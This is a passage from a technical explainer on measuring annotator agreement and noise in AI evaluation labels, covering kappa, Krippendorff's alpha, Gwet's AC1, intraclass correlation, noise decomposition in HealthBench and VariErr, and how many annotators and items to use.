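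The ICC, which doesn't model guessing, is 0 when two scores for the same item are no more alike than two scores for different items. Its value therefore depends on how much the items vary in quality. Suppose annotators don't differ systematically and their errors have a variance of 0.5. If the items' true quality has a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 0.75. If the team then tests only good chatbots, whose replies have a quality variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.33, even though the annotators are the same and their errors are no larger.

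Alpha with squared differences is close to ICC(1,1). In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 people with degrees in the relevant subjects graded 2,268 documents from search results on a scale of 0 to 4. Alpha was 0.571 and ICC(1,1) was 0.572. Both measure the reliability of one person's grade; averaging several people's grades raised it to 0.802.

### When one label is rare

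Two sets of 100 replies can have the same raw agreement and very different coefficients. In both sets below, two annotators give the same label to 80 replies, but in the skewed set nearly all of those labels are "safe".

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 40 | 78 |
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first annotator says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second annotator says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
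| **Raw agreement** | 80% | 80% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Researchers call this the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox. In the skewed set, each annotator marks 12 replies unsafe and 88 safe. If they assigned those labels at random, they would match on 78.9% of the replies (0.88² + 0.12²). They actually matched on 80%, which is 1.1 points above chance out of a possible 21.1, so kappa is 0.05. This low value is less surprising given the unsafe labels alone. Of the 12 replies each annotator marked unsafe, they shared two, compared with an average of 1.4 under random labelling.

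The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid such low values. It has the usual form, but E is the sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. Gwet assumes that annotators match by chance only on items where they guess, that a guess is equally likely to be any label, and that uneven labels are evidence that annotators rarely guessed. In the balanced set, the formula implies that annotators could have guessed on every reply, and half of all guesses match, so E is 0.5. In the skewed set, the implied share of guesses is 42%, so E is only 0.21 and AC1 is 0.75.

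### Does AC1 repair kappa?

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) reports Gwet's view that the paradox comes from an inadequate formula for expected agreement in kappa. There is a good case for this view. If two annotators each label 90% of safe replies and 90% of unsafe replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of replies however many are unsafe. Kappa is 0.64 when half the replies are unsafe but 0.25 when 5% are, even though the annotators are equally accurate in both cases. Gwet's AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76. Anyone who compared kappas across the two datasets would wrongly conclude that the second had less accurate annotators.

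Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare. If the annotators in the skewed set had agreed that two of their disputed replies were unsafe, one that each had flagged alone, kappa would have risen from 0.05 to 0.20, and AC1 from 0.75 to 0.77. Menzner and Leidner cite a simulation study in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa and was recommended for small, skewed samples.

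Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that kappa compares raw agreement with an expected rate of agreement, while AC1 compares it with an expected rate of disagreement. With two categories, the rate used in AC1, Gwet's E, is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool would differ. If raw agreement stays fixed while the labels become more unevenly distributed, kappa falls and AC1 rises. When the two annotators' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative.

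This last property is a serious problem for anyone who reads AC1 as agreement beyond chance. Two people who each marked 12% of replies unsafe at random, without reading them, would get an AC1 of about 0.73, close to the 0.75 that the annotators in the skewed set got.

In the example of the 90%-accurate annotators, a label of "unsafe" is correct 90% of the time when half the replies are unsafe. When only 5% are unsafe, it is correct 32% of the time, because most of the "unsafe" labels are then mistakes about safe replies. The annotators are as accurate as before, but their labels are much worse at picking out unsafe replies. Kappa falls to reflect this loss, but AC1 rises despite it.

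Vach and Gerke seem right that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa. AC1 is more stable, but that doesn't help if it estimates the wrong quantity. Kappa isn't right for every purpose either. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers checking an aircraft against a list of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay empty, and agreement that a defect is absent is valuable if the engineers looked for it. In a test meant to catch rare unsafe replies, agreement on the obviously safe ones is much less valuable.

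Teams can avoid much of the dispute by reporting agreement for each label separately, which requires no model of chance. In the skewed set, when one annotator chose a label, the other agreed 89% of the time for "safe" but only 17% of the time for "unsafe".

### The same effect in real data

The grades in Schmidt and colleagues' study were based on yes/no questions, one of which was whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need, with nothing important left to add. Annotators said yes in only 11.8% of cases. Fleiss' kappa on these answers was 0.411, and AC1 was 0.846.

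Working backwards from either coefficient gives a raw agreement of about 88%. Combining that with the rate of yes answers gives an estimate of the agreement on each answer. If one annotator said no, another would also say no about 93% of the time. If one said yes, another would also say yes about 48% of the time. The annotators were therefore far better than random at recognising complete documents, unlike the pair in the skewed set, but an AC1 of 0.846 alone would not show how much less they agreed on yes answers.

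The effect also matters for rubrics with several criteria, because a single coefficient for the whole rubric has to combine common and rare answers. Menzner and Leidner show that such a coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate criteria, with weights that depend on how common each answer is. Criteria with a rare answer get less weight in the version based on Fleiss' kappa and more in the version based on AC1. If the balanced and skewed sets were answers to two criteria in one rubric, the combined coefficient would be 0.44 in the kappa version and 0.69 in the AC1 version. A reader could not tell from either figure that the annotators had agreed reasonably well on one criterion and no better than chance on the other.

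Adding easy criteria can also inflate raw agreement. Menzner and Leidner describe annotators looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. They may disagree about which it shows, but they will all agree that it isn't a horse, a cow or a goat. Each extra animal on the list raises raw agreement without increasing agreement on whether the drawing shows a rabbit or a duck.

### Where the thresholds come from

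Many papers describe their agreement as "moderate" or "substantial". These words come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 proposed the following bands for kappa:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions between their bands were arbitrary, though they recommended them as a useful guideline. No experiment showed that data became fit for a purpose on crossing from one band to the next.

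Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter than Landis and Koch's. He recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. His reasoning is better, because he argues that the minimum should rise with the harm a wrong conclusion would do. But this argument supports choosing a threshold to suit each decision, and doesn't justify 0.667 or 0.8 in particular. The two conventions also conflict, since Landis and Koch call a coefficient of 0.65 "substantial" and Krippendorff considers it too low even for tentative conclusions.

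A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the number of labels. Suppose two annotators are each right 85% of the time, the labels are equally common, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining labels. Kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. The same annotators would pass Krippendorff's lower threshold just because the scheme had more labels. James describes a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with replication, where a team compares its agreement with what other annotators achieve on the same task. That would be more informative, but the team would have to pay for the work twice.

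The Landis and Koch bands are even less suitable for AC1. Vach and Gerke advise against using them for it, as does a guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Researchers still use them this way. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked what Norwegian patients reported after tonsil surgery, applied essentially the same bands to kappa and AC1, and relied on AC1 and raw agreement wherever the two coefficients diverged. Under that practice, the same labels in the skewed set would be rated "substantial" agreement by AC1 instead of "slight" by kappa.

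### Confidence intervals

A team that labelled a different 100 replies would get a different coefficient. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the coefficient the team would get with unlimited replies of the same kind. If many teams repeated the study and computed their intervals properly, about 95% of the intervals would contain that value.

The usual large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.76 for kappa in the balanced set. This covers both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement, so the estimate of 0.60 is less precise than it appears. In the skewed set, the interval is −0.17 to 0.27 for kappa and 0.63 to 0.86 for AC1. Kappa's interval is wider because kappa depends heavily on the few replies that anyone marked unsafe.

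The bootstrap is a common alternative to the formula. A computer draws items at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size. It computes the coefficient for that set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each item has to keep all its labels, because agreement is measured by comparing labels on the same item. The bootstrap can't make up for rare labels, though. In the skewed set, about 13% of the new samples would contain neither of the two replies that both annotators marked unsafe.

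Related items should also be resampled together. Schmidt and colleagues' 2,268 documents came from 292 search queries, and documents returned for the same query are likely to be hard or easy to grade for the same reasons. Treating the documents as independent would probably have made the interval too narrow, so Schmidt and colleagues resampled whole queries 2,000 times and got an interval of 0.535 to 0.604 for their alpha of 0.571. The whole interval is below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667, so an unlucky choice of queries does not plausibly explain why alpha fell short.

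A confidence interval computed by resampling items covers uncertainty about the items but not about the annotators. With two annotators, it can't show how well a different pair would have agreed. Schmidt and colleagues partly checked the effect of annotators by leaving out each one in turn. Alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single annotator was responsible for the result, though annotators recruited in another way might have produced a different one.

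A confidence interval that excludes zero is very weak evidence that the annotations are reliable. It shows only that the annotators agreed more than the model of chance predicts, and even careless annotators can do that if there are enough items. It is more useful to compare the lower end of the interval with the minimum agreement that the team set in advance.

### Agreement comes before discussion

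Annotators have to finish labelling before they discuss the items, and the team should compute agreement from those first labels. Scott's 1955 definition of agreement, which Artstein and Poesio quote, already required the two annotators to work independently. The formulas also assume independence, because they calculate E, the agreement expected by chance, by multiplying one annotator's probability of choosing a label by the other's. This makes sense only if neither annotator influences the other.

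If the two annotators from the skewed set met and settled all 20 of their disagreements, every coefficient would be 1. But if one of them was more senior or more stubborn, the labels may simply be that person's, and if the two separately labeled 100 new replies, they might well disagree on another 20.

As Menzner and Leidner describe, annotators often label a shared set first and then divide the remaining items, with one person per item, to save time and money. The agreement on the shared set is then the only evidence of how reliable the other labels are. It is relevant only if annotators worked alone on the shared set, as they did on the rest.

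Discussing disagreements on a pilot set is still useful during training, as long as the team then measures agreement on new items. The team should keep the original labels even after settling the disagreements, so that others can recompute agreement.

Removing annotators because they disagreed also raises agreement. Schmidt and colleagues could exclude an annotator for failing attention checks or for low agreement with the others, and they excluded one. Low agreement, unlike a failed attention check, isn't independent evidence of carelessness. A team that excludes people for disagreeing should report the coefficient both with and without them.

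### Choosing a coefficient

Software such as the R package irrCAC can calculate kappa, pi, AC1, alpha and raw agreement from one table of labels. This helps a team check whether a result depends on the model of chance, but it also lets them pick whichever figure looks best. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main coefficient in advance, then reporting it with raw agreement, how common each label is, and at least one alternative coefficient.

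The table below gives a reasonable main coefficient for each kind of data. When one label is rare, agreement on each label should be reported alongside the main coefficient, and AC1 is best used as a secondary figure.

| Kind of label | Two annotators | Three or more annotators | Some labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories without an order, including yes/no | Scott's pi; Cohen's kappa if differences in strictness should not count | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal |
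| Ordered levels | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal |
| Numerical scores, same annotators for every item | ICC(2,1); ICC(3,1) if a constant difference between annotators is harmless | ICC(2,1) or ICC(3,1), on the same grounds | Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences |
| Numerical scores, different annotators for different items | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1,1) | Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences |

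## Finding out why annotators disagree

Two teams can get the same agreement coefficient for different reasons. One team might have a strict annotator who fails many replies that everyone else passes. In the other, the annotators might all pass the same number of replies but choose different ones. The first team could fix the problem by talking to one person, while the second would have to look at its items and rubric. Researchers tell such cases apart by splitting the variance of the labels (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts that come from items, annotators, criteria and combinations of these.

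### Splitting the variance

Suppose three annotators score the same four replies out of 10.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cho | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The twelve scores have a variance of 3.5. Differences between the replies' averages account for 2.5 of this, and they aren't disagreement, because a good test needs replies of different quality. Another 0.67 comes from strictness, since Ana averages a point above the group and Cho a point below. The remaining 0.33 comes from scores that differ from what the reply's average and the annotator's strictness predict. For example, Reply 1 averages 7 and Ana scores a point high, so her expected score is 8, but she gave it 9. Ben's expected score is 7, but he gave it 6.

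Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named these parts in their 2021 book *Noise*. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise the book's main equation:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical. Part of it is level noise, which arises because some people are consistently stricter than others. The rest is pattern noise, which arises because people respond differently to particular cases. In the example, the squared values are 1.00 for system noise, 0.67 for level noise and 0.33 for pattern noise. System noise can be large in practice. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating is related to actual performance.

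Pattern noise has a stable part and a passing part, called occasion noise. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) illustrate stable pattern noise with a doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan. If the same doctor dismisses a patient's chest pain as a muscle strain because the clinic is running late, that is occasion noise. The doctor who scans every farmer is consistent, so pattern noise is not always one person's inconsistency, although Dlugos and colleagues sometimes equate the two.

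A rubric with several criteria adds more combinations. The table applies them to replies about a cough.

| Source of variance | Example | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One reply is better than another | None |
| Criterion | More replies recommend a doctor than name a warning sign | None |
| Item × criterion | A reply recommends a doctor but names no warning sign | None |
| Annotator | One annotator says "yes" more often on everything | Level |
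| Annotator × criterion | One annotator wants the warning sign described in detail | Stable pattern |
| Annotator × item | One annotator likes a reply's tone and is lenient with it throughout | Stable pattern |
| Annotator × item × criterion | One annotator reads "you could get it looked at" as recommending a doctor | Stable pattern |
| The same judgment repeated | An annotator says "yes" on Monday and "no" in June | Occasion |

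Calling disagreement "noise" implies that everyone should have given the same answer. That assumption suits a prescriptive rubric, but under a descriptive one, only occasion noise (the same annotator judging the same item differently at different times) is clearly unwanted.

### Designs that separate the parts

To measure strictness, a team needs annotators to judge the same items. If Ana had scored only Replies 1 and 2 and Cho only Replies 3 and 4, their averages would have been 7.5 and 2.5, and the team could not have told how much of the gap came from the replies. In a fully crossed design, every annotator judges every item. A cheaper design gives each annotator only some items in common with others.

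The team also has to record who gave each label, using one anonymous code per person throughout. If the codes change with every batch, one strict annotator looks like several people. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, a 2022 paper on finding mislabelled and difficult texts, urges dataset builders to release individual judgments and not just the majority label, because its method depends on them.

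Even a fully crossed design cannot separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise if each annotator judges each item only once. Ana's extra point for Reply 1 could reflect a lasting preference or a good mood. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had the same problem with 14,400 scores. It had only one score for each combination of writer, task and scoring components, so it had to treat the most complex interaction and random error as a single residual.

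*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) used a crossed design to examine a multilingual benchmark for generating emotional text. Three annotators judged the systems' outputs for 290 items. Among the random sources of variance, differences in the annotators' averages accounted for 29.1%, annotator × item combinations for 22.9%, and differences between items for only 7.3%. Another 32.6% was residual. Gemma-3-27B ranked first when all three annotators were included, but leaving out one annotator could put Claude 3 Haiku or Mistral Large first.

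Strictness alone cannot explain those changes in rank. When everyone judges every system, leaving out a strict annotator raises every system's average by the same amount. The annotators must therefore have differed, consistently or by chance, over which systems' outputs were better. Differences in strictness would matter more if a system had to reach a fixed score to pass, or if different annotators judged different systems.

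### Asking the same person twice

Teams can measure occasion noise directly by having annotators rate the same items again. Annotators shouldn't recognise the repeats, so teams mix them with new items and wait as long as they can. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their own ratings were highly stable, but Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from lasting differences in how people judged similarity.

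In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators gave numerical judgments of images of events, and the researchers repeated the exercise five months later. The rank correlation was 0.673 between different annotators and 0.788 between the same annotator's two sets of judgments. Differences in how strict annotators are don't affect these correlations. Treating the correlations as shares of the remaining variance gives a rough split of 67% common to all annotators, 12% from stable individual patterns (0.788 − 0.673), and 21% from occasion noise (1 − 0.788). On this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the pattern noise came from annotators being inconsistent with their own earlier judgments.

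Medical experts do this too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which 49 pathologists each diagnosed 60 breast biopsy slides, then read the same slides again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement between pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
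| Atypia (abnormal cells, but not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

For atypia, pathologists disagreed with one another 57% of the time and with themselves 47% of the time, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if they had all held the same standards. Some of the self-disagreement may not strictly be occasion noise, because a pathologist's standards can change permanently in nine months.

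A related study compared 115 pathologists with a reference diagnosis that three experts had settled by discussion. The pathologists matched it on 75.3% of readings overall but on only 48% for atypia. Before their discussion, the three experts had been unanimous on just 75% of the slides. The pathologists received one slide per case and no standard definitions, so the figures reflect ordinary practice, and a written rubric might have raised them.

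Repeat agreement can also be high. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored the same 15 tumour samples on two consecutive days for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Their second result matched their first 95.9% of the time at one cutoff and 91.4% at another. The task was narrower than a full diagnosis, and some of them may have remembered the samples from the day before.

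### Physicians on HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed expert disagreement in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a chatbot's response and one of 34 criteria, which physicians marked as "met" or "not met". Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77.0% of all judgments were "met".

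They fitted a mixed model, which estimates how much labels vary between physicians and between criteria and leaves the rest as a residual.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' 2.4% is level noise. It is large enough to matter, because a variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark about 69% of typical cases as met, and one equally lenient would mark about 82%. Unusual physicians caused few of the splits. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outliers, and removing their judgments lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

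The criterion's 15.8% mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, not that annotators disagree about them. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Rewriting a few bad criteria would therefore probably not remove most disagreements. Medical specialty also explained little, as no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably. A model that used a numerical representation of each case's full text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

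One of the paper's checks deserves more attention than it gets. Adding a term for each combination of physician and criterion halved the criterion's share of the variance. If the other half went to the new term, about 8% of the variance came from physicians who were consistently strict or lenient on particular criteria. This stable pattern noise would be more than three times the share for general strictness.

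### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas's model of the labels has no term for the case, so its residual includes differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians. They interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. But if all the physicians agreed on every case, some responses would still meet a criterion and others would not, and that variation would go into the residual. With the same criterion share, the residual would be about 84% even with no disagreement.

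The published rates allow a better estimate. With 77% of labels "met", two labels drawn at random would differ 35.4% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Two physicians who judged the same case differed about 22% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore:

(0.780 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.38

About 38% of the variance in labels is thus common to physicians judging the same case, and about 62% is disagreement. The criterion can account for at most 16 of those 38 points. The other 22 or more come from differences between cases judged on the same criterion, and they are part of the model's 81.8% residual. More than a quarter of that residual is therefore agreement about which responses were better, and the rest is disagreement.

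Borgohain and Mariathas also stress that each of their best predictors explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and suggest that much of the remainder is structural. The low percentage is weak evidence of structural causes, because whether two physicians split on a case is partly chance. Suppose physicians had a 13% chance of splitting on half of all cases and a 28% chance on the other half. A model that predicted each case's true probability would explain only 3.5% of the variance, even though physicians would be more than twice as likely to split on a case in the second half.

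Another limit is that 94.1% of cases had only two graders, so nearly every disagreement is a 1–1 tie. A tie could come from a case that divides the profession evenly, where two physicians would split half the time, or from one on which 90% of physicians agree, where two would still split 18% of the time. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas guess that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on the atypia results, which come from a different task.

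### Missing information or uncertain medicine

Borgohain and Mariathas's most useful finding concerns the conversations and comes from comparing disagreement across 8,526 cases built from 711 prompts. Physicians had agreed, in a separate process, on what kind of uncertainty, if any, each prompt involved.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
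| Only the medicine is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information or unclear phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed and that a good response should mention this. But if they don't know whether the patient is pregnant, each may assume something different and judge the response accordingly.

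Borgohain and Mariathas infer that supplying missing information could lower disagreement. This is plausible, but nobody added the missing facts and had the same conversations judged again. The comparison also doesn't hold the criteria constant, and it may be harder to judge whether a response asked for the right details than whether it gave a correct fact.

The pass rate could also explain some of the difference, for the same reason that a rare label distorts raw agreement. If physicians marked 88% of cases as met in one group and 66% in another, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.38 in both, they would disagree on 13% of cases in the first group and 28% in the second. Comparing pass rates, or chance-corrected agreement, across the three kinds of prompt would show how much of the difference the pass rate explains.

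### Annotators with lasting differences

The share for physicians on HealthBench is small, but Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that stable differences between annotators dominate in another dataset, VariErr. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it.

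Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in log-odds. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the pattern reversed, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Under the second definition, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation below typical would reject about 2%, and an annotator one standard deviation above would reject about 21%.

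Annotators were far more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items, but somewhat less likely to reject their own labels for them. The link with the consensus is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotations. The result for annotators' own labels is more informative and suggests that many departures from the consensus were readings the annotators still stood by.

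In a third analysis, 7,710 judgments of labels varied slightly more between the people judging than between items. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had different but coherent interpretations, so a single correct label fits this task poorly.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it may appear from the number of judgments, because four people are too few to estimate how much annotators in general differ. An annotator who rejects more labels may be stricter about explanations without interpreting the sentences differently. In four of the 16 pairs in the third analysis, annotators judged their own labels, so a tendency to accept their own reasoning could produce some of the apparent alliances. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared shortcuts or common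 training could produce the same pattern, and they treat their result as evidence, but not proof, of differing interpretations.

The results may differ from HealthBench's because the tasks differ. HealthBench's physicians checked responses against written criteria, whereas the VariErr annotators decided whether an explanation made sense, which leaves more room for personal standards. Because the tasks are so different and one of them had only four annotators, a team can't assume that either result applies to its own labels and has to run the analysis on them.

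### What to change

If annotators differ mainly in strictness, the team should add borderline anchor examples to the rubric. When the aim is to compare systems, having each annotator judge every system removes most of the problem without retraining.

When annotators differ on only one criterion, its wording may be the cause. The team can compare annotators' pass rates on each criterion, then ask the strictest and most lenient annotators what they thought that criterion required. Their answers should show whether to revise the rubric or explain it better.

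Occasion noise needs a different remedy, because an annotator who answers the same question differently on two occasions may understand the rubric perfectly. Shorter sessions may help if fatigue causes the changes. If the changes occur mostly in borderline cases, as with atypia, the team will need several judgments per item so that the fluctuations average out. Replacing the annotators who disagreed would achieve little, since the new ones would fluctuate too.

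A team can repair an item that lacks information by adding it, unless the omission is part of the test. For example, the writer of a conversation may leave out the patient's age to see whether the chatbot asks for it. In that case the team should leave the conversation unchanged and make the criterion more specific, such as by requiring the response to ask for the age before suggesting a dose.

Stable disagreement about particular items is the hardest to interpret, and the labels alone won't explain it. Annotators' written reasons can show whether they misread the item, knew different facts or wanted different things from the response. Chew and colleagues recommend improving items and instructions when most of the disagreement comes from items that annotators generally find difficult. When most of it comes from lasting differences between annotators, they recommend collecting repeated judgments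 and more information about the annotators, and preserving the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

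## Choosing how many annotators and items

Averaging several annotators' scores cancels some of their individual errors. The gain depends on how reliable a single annotator is, which a team can estimate before paying for most of the labels.

### The reliability of an average

Suppose each score is an item's true score plus an error. If T is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors, one annotator's reliability, as an intraclass correlation, is:

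r = T / (T + E)

If *k* annotators make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves T unchanged and divides E by *k*, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/*k*). Dividing the top and bottom by T + E gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which needs only *r* and *k*:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one annotator has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three annotators' judgments has a reliability of 0.67, five reach 0.77 and ten reach 0.87. Going from one annotator to five adds 0.37, but the next five add only 0.10, and reaching 0.95 would take 29 annotators. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of agreement in image annotation, reports a similar pattern in simulations with 2 to 18 annotators. Its agreement score rose steeply with the first few annotators and levelled off after about six to eight.

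Averaging can cancel only errors that differ between annotators. The formula defines an item's "true score" as the average score the whole pool of annotators would give it, so a mistake that everyone in the pool makes is included in the true score.

### When averaging blurs two camps

If half the annotators rate a chatbot's joke 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, the same score as a joke that everyone found mediocre. Asking more people makes the average more precise, but it still doesn't show the disagreement.

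Majority votes also hide groups who disagree with the majority. If 60% of a population considers a reply unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will label it unsafe 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The label from 101 annotators is very reliable, yet 40% of the population still disagrees with it. A majority label is fine if the team wants to know what most people think, but not if it wants to know how many users would object.

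When annotators split into camps under a prescriptive rubric, the team should clarify the rule that divides them before hiring more annotators. In the image study's simulations, consensus fell when some annotators followed one convention and the rest followed another. A team can look for camps by checking whether an item's scores form two clusters and whether the same people fall into the same cluster from item to item. If the groupings keep changing, averaging is more likely to remove the disagreement.

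### Planning from a pilot

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used the Spearman–Brown formula to decide how many annotators to hire. Their benchmark gives AI models a starting shape and asks them to turn it into the most original drawing they can. Crowdworkers then rate each drawing's creativity and recognizability from 1 to 5. The target was an average with a reliability of at least 0.75, and solving the formula for *k* gives:

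k = 3(1 − r) / r, rounded up

The value of *r* depends on the annotators and the question, so Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender first ran the full procedure on 30 drawings. They estimated *r* as 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognizability. With the creativity estimate, they would have needed seven annotators per drawing. But an estimate from 30 drawings is rough, so they used its lower 95% confidence bound, 0.21, which required twelve. Recognizability required eight by the same method, and they collected twelve ratings per drawing for each question. For 3,000 drawings, this meant 72,000 ratings instead of the 42,000 they would have collected with seven annotators.

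The cautious choice of twelve annotators seems to have been justified, because Krippendorff's alpha for creativity fell from 0.31 in the pilot to 0.25 in the full study. If 0.25 is taken as the reliability of one annotator, the average of seven would have a reliability of 0.70, below the target, while the average of twelve reaches 0.80. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also report 0.80 for the average of twelve, using a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in annotators' strictness. However, they calculated the lower bound by resampling only drawings, so it doesn't allow for an unlucky choice of annotators.

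### More items or more annotators per item

PainterBench had a fixed set of drawings. Many teams instead have a fixed budget for labels and can choose how to spread it over *N* items with *K* annotators each. If the errors are independent, a system's average score has a variance of (T + E/*K*)/*N*. For a budget of *B* = *N* × *K* labels, this equals:

(K × T + E) / B

The variance is smallest when *K* is 1, because a second label for the same item reduces only the annotators' error, while a label for a new item also reduces the chance that the test contains unusually easy or hard items. The table shows the effect for 1,000 labels if one annotator's reliability is 0.40 and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

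| Annotators per item | Items | Reliability of each item's score | Standard error of the system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 points |
| 2 | 500 | 0.57 | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.77 | 1.02 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.87 | 1.36 points |

One label per item gives the most precise score for the system and the least reliable score for each reply. A team that wants to know which chatbot is better on average should label more items. If it wants to check an automated judge reply by reply, it needs several annotators on each reply.

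The calculation assumes that new items are free. If a clinician has to write each scenario, and one scenario costs as much as 20 labels, the best number of annotators per item is √(20 × E/T). With a reliability of 0.40, E/T is 1.5, so the best number is between five and six.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated labelling budgets on real datasets with several labels per item. Spreading the labels across items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant. Second labels still helped. On IEMOCAP, a set of recordings labelled for emotion, one additional vote cut the error in predicting the panel's labels by 0.583 units, and the next cut it by 0.221. The paper warns against treating spreading labels as a universal rule, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

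### The "Forest vs Tree" simulations

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested how the objective changes the allocation between items and annotators. They fitted statistical distributions to existing datasets and used them to simulate annotators and two AI models. They drew one model's answers from the same distribution as the annotators' answers, and the other's from a slightly distorted version. This made the first model better by design, and a good test should detect that.

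They varied the total number of ratings and the number per item, then calculated a p-value for each combination. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

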